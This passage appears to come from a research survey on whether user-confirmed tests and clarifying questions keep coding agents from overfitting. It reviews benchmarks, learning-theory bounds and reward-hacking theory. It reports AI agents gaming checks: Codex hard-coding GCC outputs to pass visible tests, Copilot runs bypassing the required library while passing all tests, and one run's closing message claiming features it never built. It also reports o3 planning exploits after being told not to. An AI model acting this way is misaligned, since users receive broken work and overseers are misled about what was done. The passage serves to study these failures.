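| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28 | up to 80 | 24.78 | 36.94 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 7 | 59 | 4.62 | 13.19 |
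| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 54 | 4.28 | 6.34 |

The last two columns divide the interactive runs by whether the agent asked for and received the paths of the files to change. The first column is the average of these two, weighted by the share of runs in each group. One passage in the paper gives much lower totals for Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, which cannot be right given these figures. Dividing the first column by the second implies that, with the full issue text, Sonnet 4 resolved about 69 percent of issues and Llama about 9 percent.

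Models did better in the hidden condition than its design would suggest. If no model gained more than 74 percent from the answers, each must have resolved at least 57 percent as many issues from the summary alone as it did with them. For Sonnet 4, which the researchers ran on only 100 issues in this condition, that means resolving roughly 35 percent or more from summaries meant to be unsolvable. Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several solutions, while Qwen 3 Coder correctly guessed some missing facts from general knowledge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also suggest that models may have seen the public fixes in training. A project's code can replace some of what a user would say, which helps explain why answers made less difference here than in *ClarEval*.

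Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku obtained nearly the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet 3.5 resolved many more issues. Most of this difference is probably due to ordinary programming ability, because each model's resolve rate was a similar fraction of the rate it reached when given the full issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that models vary in how well they integrate the user's answers.

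Qwen 3 Coder more clearly failed to use what it was told. After receiving a file path, it often searched the project for that path anyway, as if following a fixed procedure. It did slightly worse on the issues where it had asked for paths, although those issues may have been harder.

Agents seem to find answers harder to use when they arrive over a longer conversation. In SWE-Interact, a benchmark from Scale Labs, a simulated user starts with a vague request and gradually adds requirements, corrections and new constraints until the agent has the whole task. The best models solved roughly 50 percent of the tasks when they received everything at once, but 25 percent in the interactive version.

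### Simulated users who hold the missing text

In most of these experiments, the simulated user has the text that the researchers removed. In *ClarEval*, if the unclear version omits the sentence about sorting in descending order, the simulated user is scripted to answer any question about order with "Sort it descending." In Ambig-SWE, one summary omitted the name of a method that failed on certain input. Sonnet 4 asked which method, and the simulated user gave the name from the original issue.

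Other benchmarks work similarly. The simulated user in *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which covers whole projects, answers from hidden records of the requirements. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) goes further by using a planning model that compares everything the user has said so far with the correct specification, then picks the single clarification that would help most. Users who need an agent's questions are unlikely to be able to make that comparison themselves.

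Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They wanted to control what information reached the agent, not to imitate real users, and they note that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a person. They say they didn't test issues that were vague to begin with because, without a complete version for comparison, they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from resolving the vagueness. But this excludes any requirement the user hasn't decided yet, since the right answer in these experiments is always written down before the agent asks and the agent only has to retrieve it.

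The simulated user in Ambig-SWE also knew things that someone reporting a bug might not. It had the developers' discussion, which may contain hints about the fix, and file paths taken from the finished fix. This extra knowledge has a limited effect on the stronger models. Sonnet 4 obtained file paths on only 12 percent of issues, and it resolved 61 percent of the issues where it did not obtain them.

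Studies with real people have measured other outcomes, such as preference. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), participants strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked clarifying questions to ordinary ones. This suggests that users may not resent being asked, but they could prefer such an assistant even if its code were no closer to what they wanted.

### Recovered information and overfitting

In Ambig-SWE, agents recovered lost information by consulting the user, and this improved their code. The experiment wasn't built to detect whether the agents became less inclined to fit tests, so the gains aren't evidence that consulting the user protects against overfitting.

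An issue counts as resolved if the patch passes a fixed set of tests, even if the patch handles only the tested cases. According to OpenAI's instructions to the annotators of SWE-bench Verified, this assumes that the issue adequately describes the correct solution and that the tests check exactly that solution. *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* (2026) points out that an agent working from an incomplete report may remove the reported symptom without restoring the intended behavior. If the tests cover only the symptom, the benchmark will count such a patch as a success.

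The answers and the tests also come from the same resolved issue, so the simulated user tends to know only what the tests check. An answer about any other requirement would not change the score, however much the user cared about it.

More importantly, the agents never saw the scoring tests, which the benchmark runs on the finished patch. The experiment therefore measures a held-out pass rate but no matching visible pass rate, so it can't measure the gap between them. An agent that uses an answer well in these conditions might treat it differently when it also has visible tests to pass and an easier way to pass them.

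Still, the missing information was one cause of wrong code that passes tests. An agent that misreads the duplicates request and then passes its own tests has taken no shortcut, so monitoring it for reward hacking would find nothing. The user's answer lets the agent correct both the function and the tests. In Ambig-SWE, the improvement also appeared on tests the agents hadn't seen, so the benefit wasn't limited to passing tests they already had. An answer in words may also convey a rule that a few confirmed tests would not, since the models that Liang and colleagues tested often failed to infer rules from examples.

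Clarifying questions don't help when an agent already knows the requirement but finds it easier to satisfy only the tests. In METR's evaluations, o3 kept planning exploits after being asked to use only the methods the designer intended. A user's answer to a clarifying question is also text in the prompt, so a model could disregard it in the same way.

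## What a finite set of answers can establish

The sceptical case against confirmed tests is a short proof that a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. A program that returns the wrong output for some list outside the tests can be made to pass every test by adding a table of the confirmed inputs and outputs, which it checks first. It still returns the wrong output for the other list. Because lists can have any length, some list always remains outside the tests, so the same construction works after any finite number of answers.

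This proves that a wrong program can pass the tests, but not that this is likely. The proof also applies to tests written by careful human programmers, whose code usually works anyway. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) identifies conditions under which one family of tools must overfit. These tools search a fixed grammar of programs and use counterexamples to correct their guesses. In general, the value of a passed test depends on how the program and the test were produced.

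### How many tests a guarantee takes

Suppose someone draws m tests independently at random from the inputs that a program will receive in use. Let e be the program's error rate, the share of those inputs on which its output is wrong. The program passes all m tests with probability (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). If it is wrong on a fifth of inputs, it passes all ten tests in a set of ten about 11 percent of the time.

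When the program comes from a set of N candidates, any of the bad ones might pass by luck. The chance that at least one candidate with an error rate above e passes all m tests is at most N × exp(−em). Setting this equal to a small failure probability d and solving for e gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − d, every candidate that passes all the tests has an error rate of at most

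(ln N + ln(1/d)) / m

Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) credit this bound to Blumer and colleagues. Their paper, *SynGuar*, applies it to tools that write programs from examples. The table shows how many tests it takes to guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent with d = 0.05.

| Where the program comes from | N | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One program, written without sight of the tests | 1 | 60 |
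| A choice among 100 fixed candidates | 100 | 153 |
| A search over all 1,000-bit programs | 2^1000 | 13,923 |

The set of candidates must be fixed before anyone draws the tests, as TiCoder's pool of 100 programs is. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the pool adds about 14 tests. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, and a thousand bits holds only about 143 characters of plain text, or a line or two of code.

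Few users would answer even 60 questions. With five random tests, the upper bound on the error rate is 60 percent for a single program written in advance. For 100 candidates, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. The calculation also assumes that every answer is right, but at the error rate of the students who tried Socrates, about seven of 60 would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues' tool overfitted when it had too few tests. Its task was to write a program that puts commas between the first four words of a text. After one example, about 10^42 programs in the tool's language still fitted. After two, it chose a program that copied the first two characters instead of the first word, because the first separator happened to come after two characters in both examples. It was still overfitting after nine examples.

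Twelve examples cut the number of programs that fit to 18. For 5 percent error and 98 percent confidence, the bound then required 137 fresh random examples, for a total of 149. If Wang and colleagues had applied the bound right after the first example, it would have required about 2,000. Narrowing the candidates first and then testing the remaining ones on new inputs therefore takes fewer examples.

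On 16 tasks of this kind, the tool found no correct programs with four random examples. It found 14 when SynGuar determined how many examples to request. With another tool and a second set of 59 tasks, the number correct rose from 36 to 53. SynGuar needed an average of 197 examples on the first set and 357 on the second. An existing program can supply that many outputs, but it is impractical to ask a person for them.

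### Some programs are more likely than others

TiCoder needed only a few answers to make large gains, so the bound is pessimistic for language models. It treats all N programs alike, but a model is far more likely to write some than others. It also allows for the case where every wrong program fails only just often enough to matter, while many of a model's wrong programs fail often enough for a few tests to catch them.

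*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) proves a version of the bound that accounts for such preferences. It replaces ln N with ln(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to the program before anyone draws the tests. For a program with probability one in a million, 337 tests guarantee at most 5 percent error. The result holds even when there are infinitely many possible programs, so the sceptic's endless supply of wrong programs is not an obstacle in itself, provided the model was reasonably likely to write the program it ends up with.

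A general rule is usually shorter than a list of special cases, and the number of examples needed also depends on program length. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) bounds this number for a search that returns the shortest program consistent with the examples. The bound grows with the length of the program sought, by about 97 examples per character for an alphabet of 128 characters and a 5 percent error rate. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that large transformers, the type of network behind current language models, favor simple hypotheses. If so, a model should rarely write the duplicates function with the stored answer by accident, because that function is the keep-one-copy program plus a special case.

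A preference for simple programs can also mislead. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a study of an idealized learning method that gives more weight to shorter programs, points out that every learning method relies on restrictive assumptions and that this preference has no independent justification. The user who wants repeated numbers dropped, for example, intends the reading that models are less likely to choose. In a large project, a table of stored outputs may even be shorter than the intended program.

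The probability p must also be taken from the model before it sees the tests. A confirmed test in the prompt shifts the model's probabilities over programs, and may make a program that stores the test's answer much more likely.

### Questions chosen to separate the candidates

The table above doesn't directly apply to a distinguishing test, because the test is chosen rather than drawn at random from actual use. Such a test can be far more informative than a random one. Suppose one list in ten contains a repeated number, and a function wrongly keeps one copy of it. The function has an error rate of 10 percent and passes five random tests 59 percent of the time, but a single question about [1,2,3,2,4] is certain to reveal the error.

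If every yes-or-no answer halved the pool, seven answers would be enough to narrow 100 programs to one, and 1,000 answers would be enough to narrow all 1,000-bit programs to one. But as with TiCoder, the remaining program is sure to be the intended one only if the pool contained it and the user made no mistakes. The answers also don't put an upper limit on the remaining program's error rate, because they cover inputs on which the candidates differed, not the inputs the program will receive most often.

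Chosen questions could still narrow down the candidate programs, as the first twelve examples did in Wang and colleagues' task. If seven answers left a single program, passing 60 fresh random tests would then give it the guarantee in the first row of the table. The seven answers wouldn't count toward the 60, since they were used to choose the program.

### What happens when the agent learns from the results

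A passed test is evidence that a program is correct only to the extent that a wrong program would probably have failed it. Once an agent has seen the test and can fit its code to it, that is no longer safe to assume.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out how quickly feedback weakens the evidence when a data analyst checks one idea after another against the same held-out data. Each result influences what the analyst tries next, so later ideas are no longer independent of the data used to test them.

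If the feedback so far amounts to k bits, it can have taken at most 2^k different forms, so it can have led the analyst to at most 2^k different next ideas. The probability of a misleading result is therefore at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. For an agent writing code, using k bits of feedback is equivalent to choosing among 2^k fixed programs. At a 5 percent error rate, each bit of feedback adds about 14 to the number of tests needed.

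The form of the feedback makes a great difference:

- **Only the overall result.** An agent tries up to ten versions, learns after each one only whether the whole suite passed, and stops at the first success. Since its only feedback before then is a run of failures, it can end with one of at most ten programs. The bound requires 106 tests.
- **The result of every test.** A single run of m tests can now reveal m bits. Covering them would take about 14 × m tests, and only m exist, so the guarantee is lost after one run.

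Coding agents normally receive the second kind of feedback, along with failed inputs and expected outputs. Once a user-confirmed test enters the prompt, the agent can see all of it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes the more restrictive kind for agents that improve themselves against a fixed benchmark. Its method releases only the decision to accept or reject each change, and accounts for every possible history of decisions when setting the standard for the next decision.

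Dwork and colleagues also ran an experiment with random labels, which no method could truly predict more than 50 percent of the time. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that appeared to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined up to 500 of the strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63 percent accurate on the held-out examples, which the analyst had used only once before, to check the correlations.

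Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, and the analyst can query the held-out data only through it. When a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, Thresholdout returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. When they differ, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out. In the experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50 percent.

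*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies the analogy to programming, where a language model's search for programs takes the analyst's place and the overfitting is visible in the code. But Thresholdout's guarantee requires a large set of independent random samples, and five tests confirmed by a user don't meet that requirement.

In practice, repeated use of a benchmark often causes less overfitting than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which concerns agents that do machine-learning research, cites several studies that found this and investigates whether it is because little information about the data reaches the agent. That explanation is less reassuring for clarification, because a confirmed test gives the agent an exact input and the output to return, while an overall score on thousands of examples conveys only a few bits.

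### When a higher score can mean a worse program

The results so far concern how much a passed test reveals. Separate theoretical work covers what happens when a system pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if one behavior can score higher on it than another while being worse by the real goal. If no such pair of behaviors exists, raising the proxy score can never make the outcome worse by the real goal.

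"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a set of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much. In this example, omissions are harmless when everything left out is worth, in total, no more than any single thing included. On a long coding task, the many small requirements that nobody asked about can easily matter more, in total, than a requirement the user confirmed.

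Their main theorem concerns policies, the rules an agent uses to choose its actions. If the policies considered can vary slightly in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true goal does or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and the proxy and the true goal each have their own weights. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The theorem applies to the set of all policies that include an element of chance, and also to the subset that comes close to the best possible proxy score.

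For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. The policies must differ in more than one dimension, because if they lie along a single line, two rewards either rank them in the same order, rank them in opposite orders, or include one that is constant.

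These theorems assume a finite environment in which the reward depends only on the current situation and action. Training a model on test results is closer to the continuous case, since training adjusts the probabilities of many actions. Choosing a finished program is closer to the finite case, because there are only finitely many programs of a given length. But the finite result guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the user's confirmed tests form one.

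If the score is whether all the tests pass, the tests are unhackable only when no passing program is worse for the user than a failing one. The duplicates example breaks this condition. The program with the stored answer passes the test on [1,2,3,2,4], while a program that handles every list correctly except those with exactly five numbers fails it, even though most users would be better off with the second program.

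This objection to confirmed tests is weaker than it may seem, because a fully correct program passes every test that the user confirmed correctly. The tests therefore never score it below a wrong program, though the two may score the same. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less demanding definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy with the best proxy score serves the true goal worse than the reference policy does. For intent clarification, a natural reference policy is the agent writing code without the confirmed tests. An experiment could then show whether working toward those tests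 leaves the user with worse code.

### Incomplete objectives that the user can update

According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), the idea that measurement diverts effort goes back to 1991, when the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that people shift their effort toward the tasks on which they are measured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how far such a shift can go and what changes when a person can revise the objective.

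"Consequences of Misaligned AI" models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. Improving an attribute uses limited resources, so the robot can eventually improve the included attributes further only by taking resources from the others. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. Overall value rises for a while, then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains in revenue and engagement quality.

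Their main theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall very low. Then pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's overall value below any given level. This holds however many attributes the objective includes, as long as it leaves one out, so in this model the sceptic is right that a longer list doesn't solve the problem.

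Coding only partly fits the model. An agent has limited time and computing power, and a faster program may use more memory or be harder to maintain. But the model assumes that the objective always rewards further improvement in the named attributes. An agent can't do better than pass every test, and once it has, it has no reason to keep sacrificing everything else. The theorem is more relevant to open-ended goals such as speed, which METR asked of o3. Code also differs from a fixed stock of resources because a more general program can improve tested and untested behavior together.

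Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person observe the state of the world at regular intervals and choose whether to keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain in something it includes. The safest choice is therefore to switch it off at once.

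The outcome changes if the robot is efficient, giving up an unnamed attribute only when doing so serves the named ones. At each interval, the person names the attributes that would currently benefit them most per unit of resources. If the robot makes only small changes between intervals, every improvement in the objective also makes the person better off. These gains can continue until the most valuable unnamed attribute is worth as much per unit of resources as the least valuable named one. If the robot can also leave every unnamed attribute unchanged, a suitable series of updates leads to the best possible state.

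This supports using clarification to revise the goal during the work, more than to collect a longer list of tests at the start. After seeing a first version of the duplicates function, a user might realize that the order of the numbers matters and say so before the agent builds on the function. But the guarantee requires a person who can see everything that has changed and knows how much each change matters. A user who sees only a closing message after hundreds of tool calls may not know what the agent neglected. The agent may also break unrelated code for no benefit, which violates the assumption of efficiency.

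Software has one advantage over the robot's world, because a user can usually restore an earlier version of the code. If the agent goes wrong between questions, the user may then lose only time, unless the agent has already deleted data or changed a system that other people are using.

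## What agents build when the agreed tests are their target

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how often an agent that works toward correct tests still writes the wrong program. Neither involved a user, but in both, a correct program passes every visible test. A user who made no mistakes would therefore have accepted all the tests, so they can stand in for tests a user has confirmed.

### Programs that grow faster than their tests

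SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues built at the company Weco AI, is the larger experiment. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents receive a full specification and visible tests of single features. The held-out tests combine features that must work together under the specification. Each reference solution passes both sets of tests.

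Zhao and colleagues tested the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode in about 2,000 runs with three search programs, which run an agent repeatedly and decide which version of the code to develop further. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their results on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out results was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search program. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap.

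Gaps also grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

Length is only a rough predictor. The fitted trend has an R-squared of 0.21, which means that length accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Long tasks also differ from short ones in other ways. Almost all of them are in C, while most of the short ones are in Python. More importantly for clarification, the visible test suites barely grow with the programs:

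| Length of reference solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The last column divides the two averages. A long task has about nine times as many lines per visible test as a short one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to interactions between features, which increase faster than the number of features. That may be right, but the benchmark can't separate the effect of a longer program from the effect of sparser tests. A user who confirms ten tests for a small script and ten for a large application would also have sparser tests for the longer program.

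### Adding the missing tests

If agents fail on combined features because no visible test covers them, adding tests that do should close the gap. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests that combined several features, then added others about as hard as the held-out tests. They kept the held-out suite the same.

On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the visible suite included combinations. Supporters of clarification would hope for this result, but the database has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tests.

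The gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on tightly connected code. They report the change in the gap but not in the two pass rates behind it, so the finished compilers may have become worse, or may only have improved more on the visible tests than on the held-out ones. On several other tasks the gap barely moved, which the researchers take as a sign that the combinations were hard to implement even for an agent that could see tests for them.

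The specification already required the database to handle combined queries, so the extra tests added no information about what the user wanted, but they did change what the agent worked on. A user-confirmed test could help in the same way even if it only repeats a requirement the user has already written down. This benefit is separate from resolving an ambiguity, and it depends on the agent being able to do the extra work.

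### Few exploits, many unfinished programs

Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they sorted the finished programs by type of failure, although they count every positive gap as reward hacking. Far more often, the features didn't work together or the program mishandled unusual cases. Weaker models produced fewer sound programs and more with disconnected features.

Much of this gap may exist because the agents lacked the ability to pass the remaining tests. The reference solutions prove that a program can pass all the tests, but they don't prove that these agents could have written one in the time they had. The larger gaps of weaker models also suggest this, as do the tasks on which tests of combined features made no difference. A user's answers to clarifying questions can't give an agent a skill it lacks.

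The compiler with stored answers is the clearest exception. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. It later ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests, and the search program, AIDE, chose it over the real compiler because AIDE compared only visible scores. Codex, unlike TiCoder's model, already had the tests when it wrote its programs, so choosing the highest scorer favored the program fitted most closely to those tests.

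An earlier study by the same group, reprinted as an appendix, examined scores with no upper limit. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program on its own, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. In 73.8 percent of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a hidden gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. The researchers count all these cases as reward hacking, but a legitimate speedup of one small part can also have no measurable effect on the speed of a large system.

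The agents were also told to review their own work for signs of exploitation. Doing so after every improvement in the visible score lowered the rate of exploitation from 78.5 to 59.1 percent, but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on a second benchmark, which consists of algorithm problems. Self-review is therefore not a dependable substitute for an outside check.

### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

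Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside their experiment. That project's target was the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs that developers use to check compilers. The compiler passed the whole suite. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents using AIDE on the same task was 55 points.

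Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 contain invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. Claude's compiler often accepted these programs, which caused nearly all of its failures. The torture suite checks that valid programs produce the right output, so nothing in it rewarded the agent for making the compiler detect errors.

The size of this gap means little. Half of the held-out tests, 150 of 299, came from the torture suite, so they weren't held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150, as its record on the full suite implies, it passed only about 66 percent of the rest. That percentage depends heavily on how many invalid programs the test writers included.

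Accounts of the project also conflict. Zhao and colleagues describe a 186,000-line compiler written under continuous human supervision, and conclude that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. But Carlini (2026), in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, his own account of the project at Anthropic, describes 16 agents working on a 100,000-line compiler "without active human intervention". His description should carry more weight on this point, so the case provides little evidence about the value of supervision.

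This case is more useful as an example of a missing question. Carlini asked for a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, which is a body of valid code. Whether accepting invalid programs was a failure depends on what else he wanted. Asking him whether the compiler must reject invalid programs would settle this for all such programs, while hundreds more tests on valid programs would not. But somebody has to think of the question, and TiCoder would miss it if all its candidate programs accepted the same invalid code.

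### A library that the tests never reached

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes a case in which some agents wrote the required code and then didn't use it. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation here than it is for SpecBench, whose agents may have failed because the work was too hard.

The researchers, who work at Microsoft, had agents rebuild one of the company's interface components, a data table written in React, using Angular instead. Both are frameworks for building web interfaces. The agents could read and run the original, so there was no doubt about how the table should behave. The written task also required the result to be a library of reusable parts, not a single demonstration page.

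Ma and colleagues judged the result with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. These tests need a page to act on, so they run against a demonstration app that is supposed to use the library. An agent can therefore pass every test without a working library by writing the tested behavior directly into the demonstration app.

Ma and colleagues tested GitHub's Copilot command-line agent under three conditions, running it three times per condition with each of two models, for a total of 18 runs. In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests any number of times and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions in only one of these two conditions told the agents to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

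The researchers then checked four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. They counted a part as bypassed if the library contained it but the demonstration used its own copy, and as omitted if the library had no working version.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed in each run | Claude: parts bypassed or omitted | GPT-5.5: tests passed in each run | GPT: parts bypassed or omitted |
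|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. When agents had the tests, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222 of them, but 7 of the 12 bypassed or omitted at least one part of the library. In the remaining run, which scored 161, the agent never used the tests. It wrote a library much like those written without them and stopped after about nine minutes.

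To confirm that the bypassed parts were unused, Ma and colleagues disabled them and reran the tests. All 12 bypassed parts in the experiment were unused. In one GPT run, for example, the demonstration passed all 29 resizing tests with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run whose demonstration used the library, switching off the resizing code made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

One GPT run put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet its closing message listed standalone table components, sorting, selection and resizing as delivered. A user who read only that message and the test results would believe the request had been met.

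Clarification could have done little here, because the agents already had a working example of the behavior and a written demand for a reusable library, and every test was correct. If a user had confirmed all 222 tests, the agents could still have passed them while neglecting the library requirement. That requirement concerns how the code is organized, which a test can't capture if it only operates the table on the agent's own demonstration page. Other checks can, such as the researchers' method of disabling the library and seeing whether tests fail, although an agent that knew about this check could start working toward it too.

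The tests did have a large benefit, bringing the table's behavior close to the original. In the four Claude runs with no bypassed or omitted parts, the library also worked. A user who only wanted a working table on one page would prefer the result of almost any run with tests to the incomplete libraries. Agents also did much more work when they had tests. Claude's runs lasted 65 to 221 minutes with tests, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without. But agents focused that work on what the tests checked. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run without access to the researchers' tests, and none in the runs with access.

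The warning may have helped. Agents bypassed or omitted parts in two of six runs with it and five of six without it, but if the warning had no effect, a difference this large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The instructions with and without the warning also differed in other ways. The warning wasn't enough for GPT-5.5, and METR's similar requests to o3 weren't enough either.

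Ma and colleagues claim to show only that this can happen, not how often. Their 18 runs cover one task and one agent product. The conditions are also harder to compare than the table suggests. Agents without the tests built no demonstration for scoring, so the researchers wrote one for each of those runs, calling the library wherever possible. One of those six libraries had no keyboard navigation of its own, yet the audit recorded no omission.

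### Precedents in program repair

In the runs with tests, the same 222 tests were both the agent's target and the measure of its success, so a score of 222 doesn't show that the table behaves correctly in cases the tests don't cover. Researchers in automated program repair had the same problem a decade earlier. Their tools edit a faulty program until it passes a set of tests, and early evaluations used those same tests to judge the repair.

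In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) judged repairs with an independent set of tests instead. Many of the faulty programs in this line of research came from students in introductory courses, whose assignments had two separate test suites, so one could guide the repair and the other could grade it. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break further tests as to fix them. The students overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found that the tools did no worse. Overfitting can therefore happen whenever a person or program edits code until a limited set of tests passes, even without a language model or any intention to cheat.

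Adding tests helps only if they are the right tests. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes using automatically generated tests to try to improve repairs for 224 bugs from real Java projects. The added tests often changed the repair but were not effective at turning incorrect repairs into correct ones. A machine can easily generate a new input, but determining the correct output is harder, especially when the only program available is the faulty one.

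*Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (Böhme, Geethal and Pham, 2019) presents LEARN2FIX, a tool that works with the person who reported a bug. It runs the faulty program on a new input, shows the person the output and asks whether the bug has appeared. It uses the answers to train a classifier that predicts what the person would say about other inputs, and the predictions help it choose what to ask next. After reaching its question limit, it passes the labeled tests to GenProg, a repair tool that edits the program until the tests pass.

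This is close to using user-confirmed tests as an agent's target. LEARN2FIX asked fewer than 20 questions per bug, and GenProg's repairs based on the answers passed a larger share of separate validation tests than its repairs based on the benchmark's hand-written tests. A few answers can therefore improve a program beyond the cases the user labeled, even when a tool optimizes against those cases. But the hand-written tests were also meant to be correct, so the advantage probably came from which inputs LEARN2FIX asked about, not from the user's approval. GenProg also makes fairly simple edits and is far less able than a modern coding agent to write a special case for each test.

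None of these experiments compares agents working toward user-confirmed tests with agents working toward unconfirmed ones. That comparison would need two groups of runs with the same number of tests, screened by users in only one group, and held-out tests based on the full requirements. Screening would probably help, because TiCoder's first proposed test often didn't match the intended behavior, and an agent working toward such a test would build the wrong behavior. Screening removes those tests, but an agent can still go wrong with the correct ones that remain, as SpecBench's agents and Copilot did.

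### When overfitting doesn't pay

An agent has less reason to fit its code to visible tests if doing so doesn't lead to success. The Qwen Team examined this in *The Verification Horizon*, using training tasks with some of the easiest shortcuts removed. The team had deleted later changes from each project's history, since these could contain the fix, and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it.

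An automated reviewer then checked each run for suspicious behavior. It flagged visible-test overfitting when the agent wrote code specialized to details like a test's sample inputs or expected text. The figures in the opening section imply that about 64 percent of unflagged runs succeeded, 12 points more than flagged runs. The correlation between the flag and success is −0.11, which is weak but clearly not positive.

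Other shortcuts were associated with success. In about 4 percent of runs, the agent found and used an existing solution, such as the published fix, and 72 percent of these runs succeeded. The difference makes sense because a published fix contains the intended change, while code fitted to a few visible tests may fail the tests that decide the result.

These figures weaken the claim that optimizing against tests must reward overfitting, since overfitting brought no visible advantage here. They don't carry over directly to an agent working for a user, because in training a separate check decided whether a run had succeeded. If an agent can stop as soon as the user's confirmed tests pass, it can finish just by fitting the code to those tests. Task difficulty could also explain the correlation.

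Reviewers can't always be sure that code they flag as overfitting really is. In one example, an agent working on Carbon, a date library, saw that the visible tests used the default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic. It added a branch that checked whether the factors were the default ones. The reviewer treated this as overfitting, and it may have been, but the agent may also have inferred a real rule from the tests. Users confirm tests so that agents will draw such inferences, and a reviewer who doesn't know the user's intent can't always tell a correct inference from a special case added only to pass the tests.

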